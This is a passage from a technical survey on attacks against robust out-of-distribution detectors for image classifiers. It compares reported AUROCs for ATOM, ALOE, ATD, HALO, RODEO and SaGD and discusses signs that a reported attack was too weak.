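The first two models were robust to these attacks, and the third was not robust at all. One possible reason is the choice of outliers, since only the third model was trained on OpenImages, a newer photograph collection. The networks and the training also differed. Chen and colleagues trained against perturbations of 8/255, while the other two teams used 0.01. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 40 attack steps per outlier during training, and Chen and colleagues used five. Meinke and colleagues observed that training ACET and ATOM gives inconsistent results and sometimes produces almost no robustness.

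The opposite happened with ATOM for CIFAR-100. The released model had an AAUC of 0.2% on SVHN at 0.01, while the version that Meinke and colleagues retrained had 67.0%. The retrained model's higher AAUC came with a lower classification accuracy of 68.3%, compared with 75.1% for the released model and 77.4% for an ordinary classifier. The retrained model would also be of little use at a fixed threshold, because a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images also accepts 97.4% of the attacked SVHN images. Meinke and colleagues think it not unlikely that a more sophisticated attack would lower its AAUC as well.

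A statement that "ACET is robust" or "ATOM is broken" therefore needs to name the model. Testers should attack the released weights if there are any, because a failed retraining is weak evidence about the original model. If they have to retrain, one run is not enough to judge the method.

### How an average over OOD sets hides failures

Chen and colleagues' main results are averages over six OOD sets. Meinke and colleagues report results for each of the same six sets for the detectors they retrained, so readers can see differences between sets that an average would hide. All results under attack are AAUCs at a budget of 0.01.

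| OOD set | ATOM, CIFAR-10, clean | ATOM, CIFAR-10, attacked | ACET, CIFAR-10, attacked | ATOM, CIFAR-100, attacked | ACET, CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.4% | 24.1% | 4.6% | 67.0% | 0.7% |
| Textures | 97.5% | 74.7% | 41.6% | 66.6% | 21.0% |
| Places365 | 82.6% | 22.0% | 3.4% | 62.1% | 4.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 77.3% | 12.1% | 2.5% | 66.7% | 4.3% |
| LSUN, resized | 100.0% | 98.4% | 91.3% | 71.3% | 77.0% |
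| iSUN | 100.0% | 98.8% | 92.1% | 73.7% | 78.2% |
| Mean | 92.0% | 55.0% | 39.3% | 67.9% | 30.9% |

ATOM's mean of 55.0% for CIFAR-10, slightly better than chance, is not representative of any single set, since none came within 19 points of it. On three sets the attack pushed most OOD images above most ID images, and on two it had almost no effect. For CIFAR-100, ATOM's mean of 67.9% is a fair description of all six sets.

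Results on resized LSUN and iSUN differ by at most 2.4 points in every attacked column, so an average over the six sets counts nearly the same result twice. Leaving out both would lower ATOM's CIFAR-10 mean to 33.2%.

It is unclear why ATOM and ACET resisted the attacks so well on these two sets. They may have learned to recognise artifacts that resizing leaves in the pixels, and a change of 0.01 may be too small to remove them. ATOM's perfect clean score on both sets fits this explanation. Alternatively, the detectors' scores may be so flat around these images that even the ensemble got stuck.

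The original tests add to the doubt, because the same two sets, resized LSUN and iSUN, had the lowest attacked AUROCs for two of the four released models. ATOM for CIFAR-10 had 71.8% on resized LSUN and 68.4% on iSUN, but above 96% on the other four sets. ACET for CIFAR-100 had 18.6% and 19.9% on these two sets and up to 95.4% elsewhere, although its reported mean was 59.45%. For the other two models, Places365 had the lowest AUROC. The resized pictures may have been the ones for which PGD found a gradient in ATOM for CIFAR-10 and ACET for CIFAR-100. The set with the lowest AUROC can therefore be the one where the attack worked best, even if the detector is more vulnerable on another set. For ATOM for CIFAR-10, SVHN was among the four sets above 96% in the original test, but its AUROC fell to 8.6% under the stronger attack.

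It is especially easy for a detector to look robust on random noise. Against uniform noise, the retrained ATOM and ACET models all had AAUCs of at least 99.9%, but even an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with no defence had 83.1%, compared with 0.3% on SVHN. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper that introduced ACET tested robustness only around random noise.

Detectors can also fail under attack on outliers similar to those used in training. The CIFAR-10 versions of ATOM and ACET that were retrained with outliers from OpenImages had AAUCs of only 22.3% and 5.6% on new images from that collection. Even before the attack, ATOM's AUC on these images was only 73.4%.

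An attacker can usually choose the starting image, so a paper should report results for each OOD set separately and highlight the lowest. The mean across sets can still help compare two detectors if both were tested with the same attack on the same sets.

### What plain PGD found at 8/255

When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered only the OOD images, ATOM for CIFAR-100 still had an AUROC of 72.8% under their PGD attack at 8/255, as reported earlier. Meinke and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.2% to 15.0% at a third of that budget. Both results can be correct, because each is only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC for the OOD sets tested. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' eight sets included handwritten digits, birds, flowers and household objects, but not SVHN. Their attack also used a single random start, so it may have got stuck on many images, as PGD did in the original tests.

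For CIFAR-10, the same attack lowered ATOM's AUROC from 98.3% to 44.7%, which is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues also used 100 steps at 8/255, with five restarts instead of one, but measured an AUROC of 83.78%, 39 points higher. Both papers used Places365, LSUN and iSUN as OOD sets, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues report only the average over all their sets, so the two attacks cannot be compared on shared data.

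The step size is another possible cause. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' rule gives steps of about 0.0008, a fifth of Chen and colleagues' default of 1/255. Shorter steps are less likely to jump from a slope onto a plateau. Testing both step sizes on the released model with the same OOD set would show how much of the difference comes from the attack.

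## Attacking both sides with larger perturbations

In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues mainly attacked ALOE and OSAD, two defences meant to resist attacks on both ID and OOD images. ATOM was a secondary target because its developers never tried to protect ID images. The team ran PGD on the final detection score through the whole detector, allowed changes of up to 8/255, and altered the ID images, the OOD images, or both.

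CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were the ID data. The eight OOD sets were MNIST, TinyImageNet, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, and one set each of bird, flower and household-object pictures. The team trained every defended baseline with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tried four detection scores on most of them. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight OOD sets. For HAT, OSAD and ALOE, it uses the detection score that did best overall.

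| ID data | Detector and score | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |
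| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 5.3% | 27.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | HAT, Mahalanobis | 81.0% | 58.7% | 60.3% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | OSAD, Mahalanobis | 61.5% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE, Mahalanobis | 79.3% | 51.6% | 54.3% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 87.7% | 73.4% | 73.9% | 55.3% |

HAT (helper-based adversarial training) defends classifiers by training them on attacked ID images, without outliers. The OpenMax score recalibrates the logits to estimate how likely an image is to belong to no known class. ATD is the team's own detector.

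When both ID and OOD images were attacked, the undefended vision transformer ranked almost every OOD image above every ID image. HAT, which was trained without outliers, did better than the two defences designed for OOD detection.

The paper's main claim, that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing, holds at 8/255 with both sides attacked, where none of them reached 50%. But when the attacker altered only one side, HAT, OSAD and ALOE all stayed above 50% on CIFAR-10. At 4/255, HAT scored 63.3% even with both sides attacked.

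### What an attack on both sides measures

The worst-case AUC used so far lets the attacker raise OOD scores. If the attacker can also lower ID scores, it becomes

$$\Pr\Big[\min_{v\in B(x,\epsilon)}h(v)\;>\;\max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}h(u)\Big].$$

Suppose an ID image scores 0.7 and an OOD image scores 0.4, and an attacker can move either score by 0.2. Lowering the ID score to 0.5 or raising the OOD score to 0.6 doesn't change which image scores higher, but doing both does. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe attacking both images as effectively doubling the perturbation budget.

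Few attackers would want to attack both sides at once. Someone who wants a car to ignore fog gains nothing by also making clear roads look unfamiliar to it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues concede in an appendix that attacking one side is "more reasonable in practice", and Lyons Keenan and colleagues call attacking both more speculative.

The figure is still useful, because a deployed detector has one threshold and may face either attack. Let $a$ be the share of attacked ID images that the detector accepts at some threshold, and $r$ the share of attacked OOD images that it rejects. Every accepted ID image scores higher than every rejected OOD image, so at least $a\cdot r$ of all ID-OOD pairs are ranked correctly, and the AUC with both sides attacked is at least that high. For ATD on CIFAR-10, that AUC is 69.3%. No threshold can therefore raise both shares above 83.3%, and one that accepts 95%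 of attacked ID images rejects at most 73% of attacked OOD images.

### How ALOE and ATD learn from attacks

The team behind ATOM also developed ALOE (Adversarial Learning with inliner and Outlier Exposure). Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, train a classifier to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{u\in B(x,\epsilon)}-\log p_y(u)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}-\frac1K\sum_k\log p_k(u)\Big],$$

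with $\lambda=0.5$. The second term, which pushes attacked outliers towards equal class probabilities, is the one that Bitterwolf and colleagues used in their version of ACET. ALOE adds the first term, ordinary adversarial training on ID images, and any score based on the softmax can then serve as the detector.

ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) starts from a classifier trained with HAT, removes its last layer and keeps the rest fixed as a feature extractor. A discriminator on top learns to tell the features of attacked ID images from those of attacked outliers, which come from a collection of food photographs, and from fake features produced by a generator network. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not attack the fake features, because the generator already makes them to fool the discriminator.

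Most of ATD's robustness depends on the extractor. Replacing it with an ordinarily trained one reduced the AUROC with both sides attacked from 69.3% to 2.9%. Keeping the robust extractor but training the discriminator ordinarily gave 51.1%.

### How strong the 2022 attacks were

The evaluation used 10 PGD steps against the baselines and 100 against ATD, all from a single random start. The shorter attacks favour the baselines, because an attack that is too short can only make a detector look better than it is. Longer attacks on the baselines could only have widened ATD's lead.

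Ten steps seem to have been nearly enough anyway. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues varied the number of attack steps, the AUROC settled by 10 steps for HAT and OSAD but took 50 for ATD. They did not run this check for ALOE.

ATD's own score needs more scrutiny because it supports a claim of robustness. An attack with one random start is little evidence for a new defence, and results on the released ATOM models show that even a longer run of the same attack can be badly misleading. The team therefore also ran AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks designed for classifiers. With both sides attacked, AutoAttack lowered ATD's AUROC only from 69.3% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.3% to 54.5% on CIFAR-100. Images crafted against seven other models lowered AUROC much less, leaving it at 86.5% or higher on CIFAR-10.

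A bigger problem is that the averages combine very different results. For CIFAR-10 with both sides attacked, ATD's AUROC ranged from 47.0% on TinyImageNet to 93.7% on flowers. For CIFAR-100, it was below 50% on five of the eight sets, and the other three (digits, birds and flowers) raised the mean to 55.3%. A few results also contradict the claim by Azizmalayeri and colleagues that ATD is more robust than the other methods even on individual OOD sets. For example, with CIFAR-100 as ID data, MNIST as OOD data and both sides attacked, HAT's AUROC was 94.3% and ATD's was 86.3%.

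### Whether the study refuted ALOE

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are far from robust, "contrary to what has been claimed previously for methods such as ALOE and OSAD". The criticism of OSAD is fair, because its developers had aimed their attack at the classifier, and an attack on the detector with the same budget did far more damage. ALOE differs because Chen and colleagues had already attacked its score on both sides, but mainly at 1/255, an eighth of the budget used in the later study.

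Their appendix reports results for perturbations up to 4/255. ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 91.3% at 1/255, 83.3% at 2/255, 73.5% at 3/255 and 75.5% at 4/255. For a single model, AUROC under the worst-case attack cannot rise as the budget grows, so the increase from 3/255 to 4/255 suggests that they trained a new model for each budget.

The HALO paper and *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) later retested ALOE while proposing their own detectors. All results below are for CIFAR-10 with both sides attacked.

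| Tested by | Budget | PGD steps | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1/255 | 10 | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 4/255 | 10 | not given | 75.5% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 4/255 | 10 | 84.3% | 37.3% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 8/255 | 10 | 84.3% | 28.7% |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 8/255 | 40 | 76.5% | 35.9% |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | 8/255 | 1,000 | 97.8% | 5.0% |

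ALOE failed in three tests by two separate groups when the attacker altered both sides at 8/255. This is a limitation for anyone who needs robustness to perturbations that large, but Chen and colleagues never claimed that ALOE provides it.

At 4/255, the two papers' results differ by 38 points. Both used the same number of attack steps, so a longer search does not explain the gap. However, the models and some of the OOD sets were different. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained their model for 8/255, and its much lower clean AUROC shows that this heavier training had already made it much worse at ordinary detection. The gap is therefore a reason to doubt the 75.5%, but it does not refute it.

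None of the later tests covers ALOE's main claim, 91.3% at 1/255. The original attack at that budget was coarse, with a step size as large as the budget and a single random start. A stricter test would attack the original models with smaller steps and several restarts, and would take little compute. So far, no one has refuted or independently confirmed the claim. ATOM's claim, by contrast, failed at a smaller budget than the one its developers had used.

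The 5.0% may also come from a different kind of model. That model's clean AUROC is 97.8%, close to the original ALOE trained for 1/255 and far above the versions trained for 8/255. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute the differences between their results and published ones to their larger perturbation budget and to attacking all test images.

### Whether altered ID images should count

All these teams agree that an OOD image should stay OOD after an invisible change, but they disagree about ID images. Chen and colleagues allow only changes that preserve an image's meaning, so they conclude that an altered ID image is still ID. Their example is a stop sign that a detector rejects after a small change, so a car does not respond to it.

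Chen and colleagues also altered ID images by at most 1/255 to fool the classifier and counted how many the detectors rejected, at thresholds that reject 5% of clean ID images. The detectors rejected between 4.0% and 13.0% of the altered images on CIFAR-10, and between 0.1% and 8.1% on CIFAR-100. They take this as a sign that such images are closer to in-distribution than to OOD.

This is weak evidence because it shows how detectors treat altered images, but the dispute is about how they should treat them. In addition, most of the detectors tested rely on softmax confidence, which attacks on a classifier often raise.

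Meinke and colleagues treat an ID image with something like camera noise as still in-distribution, but say that one with a highly atypical perturbation should arguably count as OOD. An attacker's perturbation is usually highly atypical, even if a person cannot see it. The adversarial-example detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked rest on the same idea, since they are meant to flag altered ID images. A detector cannot treat the same perturbed image as both ID and OOD, so a test has to use the definition that the paper under test adopts.

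Meinke and colleagues also object to the loss of classification accuracy, which depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 1/255, ALOE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.9%, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, ALOE lost 3.6 points. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Lyons Keenan and colleagues reached only 81% to 84%. These classifiers used a different network, but that is unlikely to explain a loss of about ten points.

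Which side is right for a given system depends on what happens to rejected images. Sending an altered image to a person is better than letting the classifier mislabel it, but the rejection is a failure if the classifier would still have read the stop sign correctly. A test could separate these cases by checking whether the classifier still correctly labels each ID image that the attack causes the detector to reject.

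Training a detector to resist attacks on ID inputs does not protect it against attacks on outliers, or vice versa. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained small networks on points in a plane, with two ID classes and two regions of outliers. Networks trained on attacks against only one side remained vulnerable on the other, and only the network trained on attacks against both resisted both. This is consistent with ATOM's collapse when an attacker alters ID images.

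### An outside test of ATD

In 2025, Lyons Keenan and colleagues at the University of Melbourne retrained ATD and several other detectors on the same ResNet-18 architecture and attacked them at 8/255 with 40 PGD steps of 0.5/255. Their group has no members in common with the ATD team at Sharif University of Technology. The OOD sets were CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST. The averages below come from their results for each set, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. TRADES, like HAT, is a defence for classifiers that uses no outliers.

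| Detector | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked | Both attacked, without MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 48.6% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% | 34.9% |
| OSAD | 79.1% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% | 39.6% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% | 58.8% |

ATD falls from 69.3% to 48.9%, and without MNIST it does no better than OSAD. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's unstable training with a generator makes it overfit to simple images such as digits.

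Two differences between the tests explain much of the drop. The new test uses a different choice of OOD sets, leaving out flowers, where ATD had its highest score. The training data also differs. ATD's original extractor was trained on extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, with labels predicted by another classifier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues withheld these images in their main comparison because the other methods did not have them. They then ran a second comparison in which ATD and HALO both trained on 500,000 extra images, with a slightly different network and for eight times as many epochs.

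Four OOD sets appear in both papers, which allows a direct comparison of ATD with both sides attacked.

| OOD set | Original test, 2022 | Outside test, no extra data | Outside test, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 47.0% | 40.6% | 52.3% |
| Places365 | 60.7% | 38.8% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.0% | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Mean | 59.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |

ATD's CIFAR-10 result held when another group trained and attacked the detector. With extra data, that group's results match the original quite well. However, easy OOD sets considerably raised the original average of 69.3%.

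The result did not carry over to larger datasets. With TinyImageNet as ID data, Azizmalayeri and colleagues had reported an AUROC for ATD of 88.3% on clean images and 63.5% with both sides attacked at 4/255. The Melbourne version averaged 57.4% on clean images and 29.5% under attack at only 2/255. The two evaluations again used different OOD sets, but the Melbourne version's clean AUROC was also only 57.1% on Places365. Because this version barely worked on clean images, its results provide little evidence about how robust the original was. The retraining may have failed, or ATD may need a better feature extractor than the one used here.

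### HALO's own scores

HALO (Helper-based AdversariaL OOD detection) uses the same ingredients as ALOE but keeps clean performance and robustness apart. ALOE trains only on attacked images. HALO trains on clean ones and adds a penalty for how much an attack can change the output. For an outlier $z$ the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z),\mathcal U\big)+\beta\max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z),p(u)\big),$$

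where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $\mathcal U$ gives every class the same probability. The first part asks for an undecided output and the second for a stable one. ID images get the same penalty together with the usual classification loss. A further term for ID images, the "helper", moves each image twice as far as the attack did and uses the label that an ordinary classifier gives to the attacked image. This discourages the network from staying constant well beyond the budget, which would cost accuracy.

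Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked their attack in several ways. With both sides attacked, increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 120 lowered HALO's average AUROC only from 62.2% to 61.8%. Images crafted against ATD were much less effective than images crafted against HALO itself. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, they left HALO's AUROC at 69.2%, compared with 45.5% for PGD run directly on HALO. A version of Square Attack with 1,000 iterations left it at 68.6%. Neither of these black-box attacks beat PGD, although one of them might have if HALO's gradients were badly masked.

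HALO's main results use GEN as the detection score, but the PGD attack raised or lowered a simpler measure of how even the class probabilities are. The two are closely related, but nobody has shown that the image that best attacks one also best attacks the other. Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn that attacking this measure may overestimate robustness for scores that do not depend on how even the probabilities are. They used AutoAttack only to test classification accuracy. A new test should attack GEN directly, from several starting points.

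HALO's lead over ATD also shrinks when both have extra data. With both sides attacked, HALO then averages 60.8% and ATD 59.1%. ATD still scores higher on MNIST, and without that dataset the averages are 59.1% for HALO and 51.7% for ATD.

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, no method reached 50% AUROC on any OOD set when both sides were attacked. HALO averaged 30.3% and TRADES 32.4%. Even with only one side attacked, HALO averaged about 52%, barely better than chance. To test whether the number of classes caused these low scores, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on the first 25, 50 and 75 classes of CIFAR-100. With 25 classes and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the AUROC with both sides attacked rose only from 24.1% to 30.7%, so most of the difficulty must have another cause.

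HALO did best on German traffic signs, where it kept 94.3% with both sides attacked at 8/255, compared with 81.0% for ATD and 53.9% for ALOE. The only OOD images in that test were textures, which look very little like signs. A car's detector would also have to reject advertisements and damaged signs.

### RODEO and the choice of outliers

RODEO changes the training outliers, which Mirzaei and colleagues argue help most when they are varied and close to the ID data. They illustrate the benefit of closeness with two normal distributions. Suppose ID inputs are centred at 0 and test outliers at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier puts its boundary halfway between the ID data and its training outliers. If the training outliers are also centred at 4, the boundary is at 2, and an attacker who can move inputs by 0.5 causes errors on 6.7% of ID inputs and 6.7% of test outliers.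 If the training outliers are centred at 6, the boundary is at 3, and the same attack causes errors on only 0.6% of ID inputs but 30.9% of test outliers.

RODEO makes outliers that are close to the ID data by adding noise to ID images and having an image generator remove it while steering the result towards a related but different label, such as "nail" for a screw. It then trains a classifier, which has an extra class for outliers, on attacked versions of both the ID images and the outliers.

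The team attacked both sides with perturbations of up to 8/255, using 1,000 PGD steps and 10 restarts, and ran the same attack on ATD. Against RODEO they also used AutoAttack and Adaptive Auto Attack. The latter is a single gradient-based attack that adapts its starting directions. Most of the OOD sets were the same as in the 2022 study.

| ID data | Detector | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
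|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 94.3% | 69.1% | 68.8% (2022 test) | not run |
| CIFAR-10 | RODEO | 93.2% | 69.5% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 87.7% | 54.8% | 54.5% (2022 test) | not run |
| CIFAR-100 | RODEO | 88.1% | 64.7% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

Running the attack with ten times as many steps and ten times as many restarts lowered ATD's scores by at most half a point from the 2022 figures, so the original attack had not stopped too early. RODEO and ATD are practically tied on CIFAR-10, but RODEO is about 10 points ahead on CIFAR-100.

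The generated outliers matter more when the ID data look unlike everyday photographs. In a separate test, Mirzaei and colleagues trained on one class at a time and treated the remaining classes as outliers. On CIFAR-10, using ImageNet pictures instead of generated outliers lowered the attacked AUROC only from 70.2% to 69.3%. The same change lowered it from 94.6% to 42.8% on MNIST and, with a budget of 2/255, from 68.6% to 1.3% on head scans. RODEO itself scored only 14.9% on the product photographs of MVTec-AD and 33.8% on SVHN.

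The RODEO and ATD papers share several authors, so this confirmation of ATD's score was not independent. Neither HALO nor RODEO appears to have been independently tested in this way. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite RODEO but leave it out of their comparison. We can't tell from the published averages whether HALO or RODEO is better, because ATD scores 69.1% in RODEO's test and between 48.9% and 59.1% in HALO's. Mirzaei has since worked on AROS, another robust detector, but it is unclear how strong the attack used to evaluate it was.

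## Signs that a reported attack was too weak

Readers who cannot rerun an attack can still check a paper's tables for patterns that should not occur if the attack worked. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues collected such checks from defence papers whose evaluations had failed. They call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defences would probably satisfy every item on it, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. A failed check is therefore a reason to distrust the attack, but it doesn't show that the detector is weak.

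### The budget curve

Every detector must fail once the perturbation budget is large enough. If the attacker alters both ID and OOD images, the point of failure is known exactly. At $\epsilon=0.5$, every image can become the same uniform grey image $g$, so for any ID image $x$ and any OOD image $z$

$$\min_{v\in B(x,\epsilon)}h(v)\ \leq\ h(g)\ \leq\ \max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}h(u).$$

No pair can then count as correctly ranked, so the worst-case AUC is 0. Even an attacker without gradients could turn every image the same uniform grey and get an AUROC of 50%, so a higher figure at this budget proves that the attack failed. If the attacker alters only OOD images, success is guaranteed only at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace each one with the highest-scoring ID image. Real detectors should fail at much smaller budgets. Carlini and colleagues note that changes of 0.2, or 51/255,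 make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

The AUROC of a fixed model on fixed images should also never rise as the attack budget grows. A rise doesn't indicate a weak attack if the paper trained a new model for each budget, as ALOE probably did.

A curve can also flatten because of the attack's settings. Ten steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 20/255, so the curve stops falling at about that budget for any detector. A robust detector's curve declines slowly at small budgets, so the largest budgets are the most informative part of the curve.

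### Steps, restarts and the ranking of attacks

Once an attack has converged, doubling the number of steps should barely change the result. If more steps keep lowering the AUROC, the reported figure is too high. For perturbations of up to 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255, though the attack on one defence needed a million. They also recommend at least ten random starting points.

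An attack that looks converged may still be weak, because it can be stuck on a plateau. Longer runs barely lowered the scores of the released ATOM models, but a stronger attack made those scores collapse. When the step size is $2.5\,\epsilon/N$ for $N$ steps, a longer run may also do slightly worse without anything being wrong, because it covers the same total distance in smaller steps.

Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, and white-box attacks, which have more information, should beat random noise, adversarial images made for other models and gradient-free attacks. If a gradient-free attack does better than a white-box one, the detector is probably masking its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image, since an average can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

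A small reversal may just mean that the two attacks used different objectives. If a gradient-free attack does worse than a gradient-based one, that is only mild reassurance, because gradient-free attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image and tend to fail against randomised models. HALO's evaluation, for example, ran Square Attack for only 1,000 iterations.

### Undefended detectors and the score during an attack

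The code used to attack a defended detector should also break an undefended one. Published attacks at 8/255 have brought undefended detectors to an AUROC close to 0%, so an AUROC that stays at 50% or more suggests the attack is badly aimed. Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing only the parts of the detector meant to provide security. If the rest still appears robust, some other part is probably interfering with the attack. This check can wrongly suggest that an attack is weak if the "undefended" version still contains a component that adds robustness, such as an adversarially trained encoder.

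The attacker's objective should improve during a run. If it stays flat from the first step, the gradient is zero or disconnected. If it jumps up and down, the steps may be too large, although some jumping near the end is normal for signed steps. Testers should also plot the detection score, because an attack can steadily improve the wrong objective.

Papers rarely print such plots, but readers can do a rough version of the check from a results table. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack on the detection score should never raise the AUROC above its clean value. Small increases can come from testing the attack on a different sample of images.

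### SaGD

SaGD (Sharpness-aware Geometric Defense) uses no outliers in training. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, train a network on attacked ID images and map its features onto two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space. Adversarial training tends to make the loss surface rugged, so their optimiser steers training towards weights around which the loss is flat. The detection score depends on the distance from an image's features to those of its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images, and a large distance indicates that the image is OOD.

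The attacks changed pixels by up to 8/255 in ten steps of 2/255. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six OOD sets. FGSM is a single-step attack, FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and Jitter is the attack that SaGD trains on.

| Attack | SaGD, CIFAR-10 | ATD, CIFAR-10 | SaGD, CIFAR-100 | ATD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.77% | 94.15% | 87.26% | 82.90% |
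| FGSM | 92.99% | 90.70% | 86.78% | 76.37% |
| PGD | 94.70% | 79.63% | 88.13% | 66.18% |
| Jitter | 95.05% | 87.60% | 88.15% | 80.07% |
| FAB | 94.68% | 92.38% | 87.88% | 82.90% |
| Carlini–Wagner (CW) | 95.80% | 79.69% | 87.32% | 76.06% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 94.18% | 88.41% | not given | not given |
| APGD, 1,000 steps | 94.50% | 85.36% | not given | not given |
| AutoAttack | 93.01% | 83.86% | not given | not given |

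Several of the reported results fail checks of attack strength. On CIFAR-100, four of the five attacks raised SaGD's AUROC. On CIFAR-10, one step of FGSM did more damage than ten steps of PGD, and about as much as the whole AutoAttack ensemble. FAB left ATD's CIFAR-100 result unchanged to two decimals, so it may have returned the original images. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 steps of APGD did less damage to ATD than ten steps of PGD did.

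The undefended detectors also scored too high under attack. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, ODIN had an AUROC of 55.22% under PGD, whereas Chen and colleagues' attack had reduced it to 0.18% at the same budget. SaGD's network, without adversarial training or the special optimiser, kept 87.81% when Li and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance as the score. ATD's 79.63% is about 10 points higher than its developers had measured with both ID and OOD inputs attacked, even though the new OOD sets left out digits and flowers, two of the easiest for ATD.

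According to the main text, the attacks target both ID and OOD images, but the loss they maximise isn't given there. In their standard form, all five change a classifier's label. Changing the label doesn't necessarily change the distance to the nearest training images, which would explain why the AUROC sometimes rises.

An experiment with other training attacks fits this explanation. A version of SaGD trained on PGD images had an AUROC of 60.31% on clean images and 95.19% under FGSM. Li and colleagues take the second figure as a sign of robustness to that kind of attack, but an attack aimed at the detection score could have kept the AUROC at 60.31% by leaving the images unchanged.

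The paper calls its APGD tests "adaptive attacks", but APGD adapts only its step size, not its design, to the detector.

Li and colleagues also varied the PGD budget on CIFAR-10. At $\epsilon=16$, presumably 16/255, SaGD's FPR95 doubled while its AUROC fell by 6.72%, to about 88% or 89%. These results are compatible because an attack can hurt FPR95 much more than AUROC, as it did with ProoD. The doubling shows that the attack had some effect, but an AUROC of 88% at 16/255 would still be extraordinary. Li and colleagues don't discuss any larger budget in the text at which the AUROC would have to collapse.

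These attacks therefore neither test nor refute SaGD's claim. A better attack would directly lower the distance for OOD images and raise it for ID images. Feature matching would also suit this score.

### AROS and its stable equilibria

AROS (Adversarially Robust OOD Detection through Stability) tries to undo an attacker's changes inside the network. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, build the detector in four steps:

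1. Adversarially train a classifier on ID images and remove its last layer. The rest is an encoder that turns an image into a feature vector $r$.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the features of each class and sample unlikely points from it. These serve as artificial outliers, so AROS needs no OOD images.
3. Pass $r$ through a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE), a layer that moves its input along a path instead of transforming it once. The path starts at $z(0)=r$ and follows $dz/dt=F(z)$ until $t=5$, where $F$ is a small trained network.
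4. Classify the endpoint as ID or OOD with a final layer whose two weight vectors are orthogonal. The probability of the OOD class is the score.

A point where $F(z)=0$ is an equilibrium, because a path that starts there never leaves. The equilibrium is stable if nearby paths stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. Close to an equilibrium, stability depends on the matrix $A$ of derivatives of $F$ at that point. If all the eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real parts, small displacements die out. For example, a displacement that decays at rate 1 shrinks to $e^{-5}\approx0.7\%$ of its original size by $t=5$.

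Computing eigenvalues during training is expensive, so AROS uses a simpler condition. Every eigenvalue of $A$ lies within $\sum_{j\neq i}|a_{ij}|$ of some diagonal entry $a_{ii}$. If each diagonal entry is negative and larger in size than the rest of its row combined, no eigenvalue can have a positive or zero real part. The training loss is

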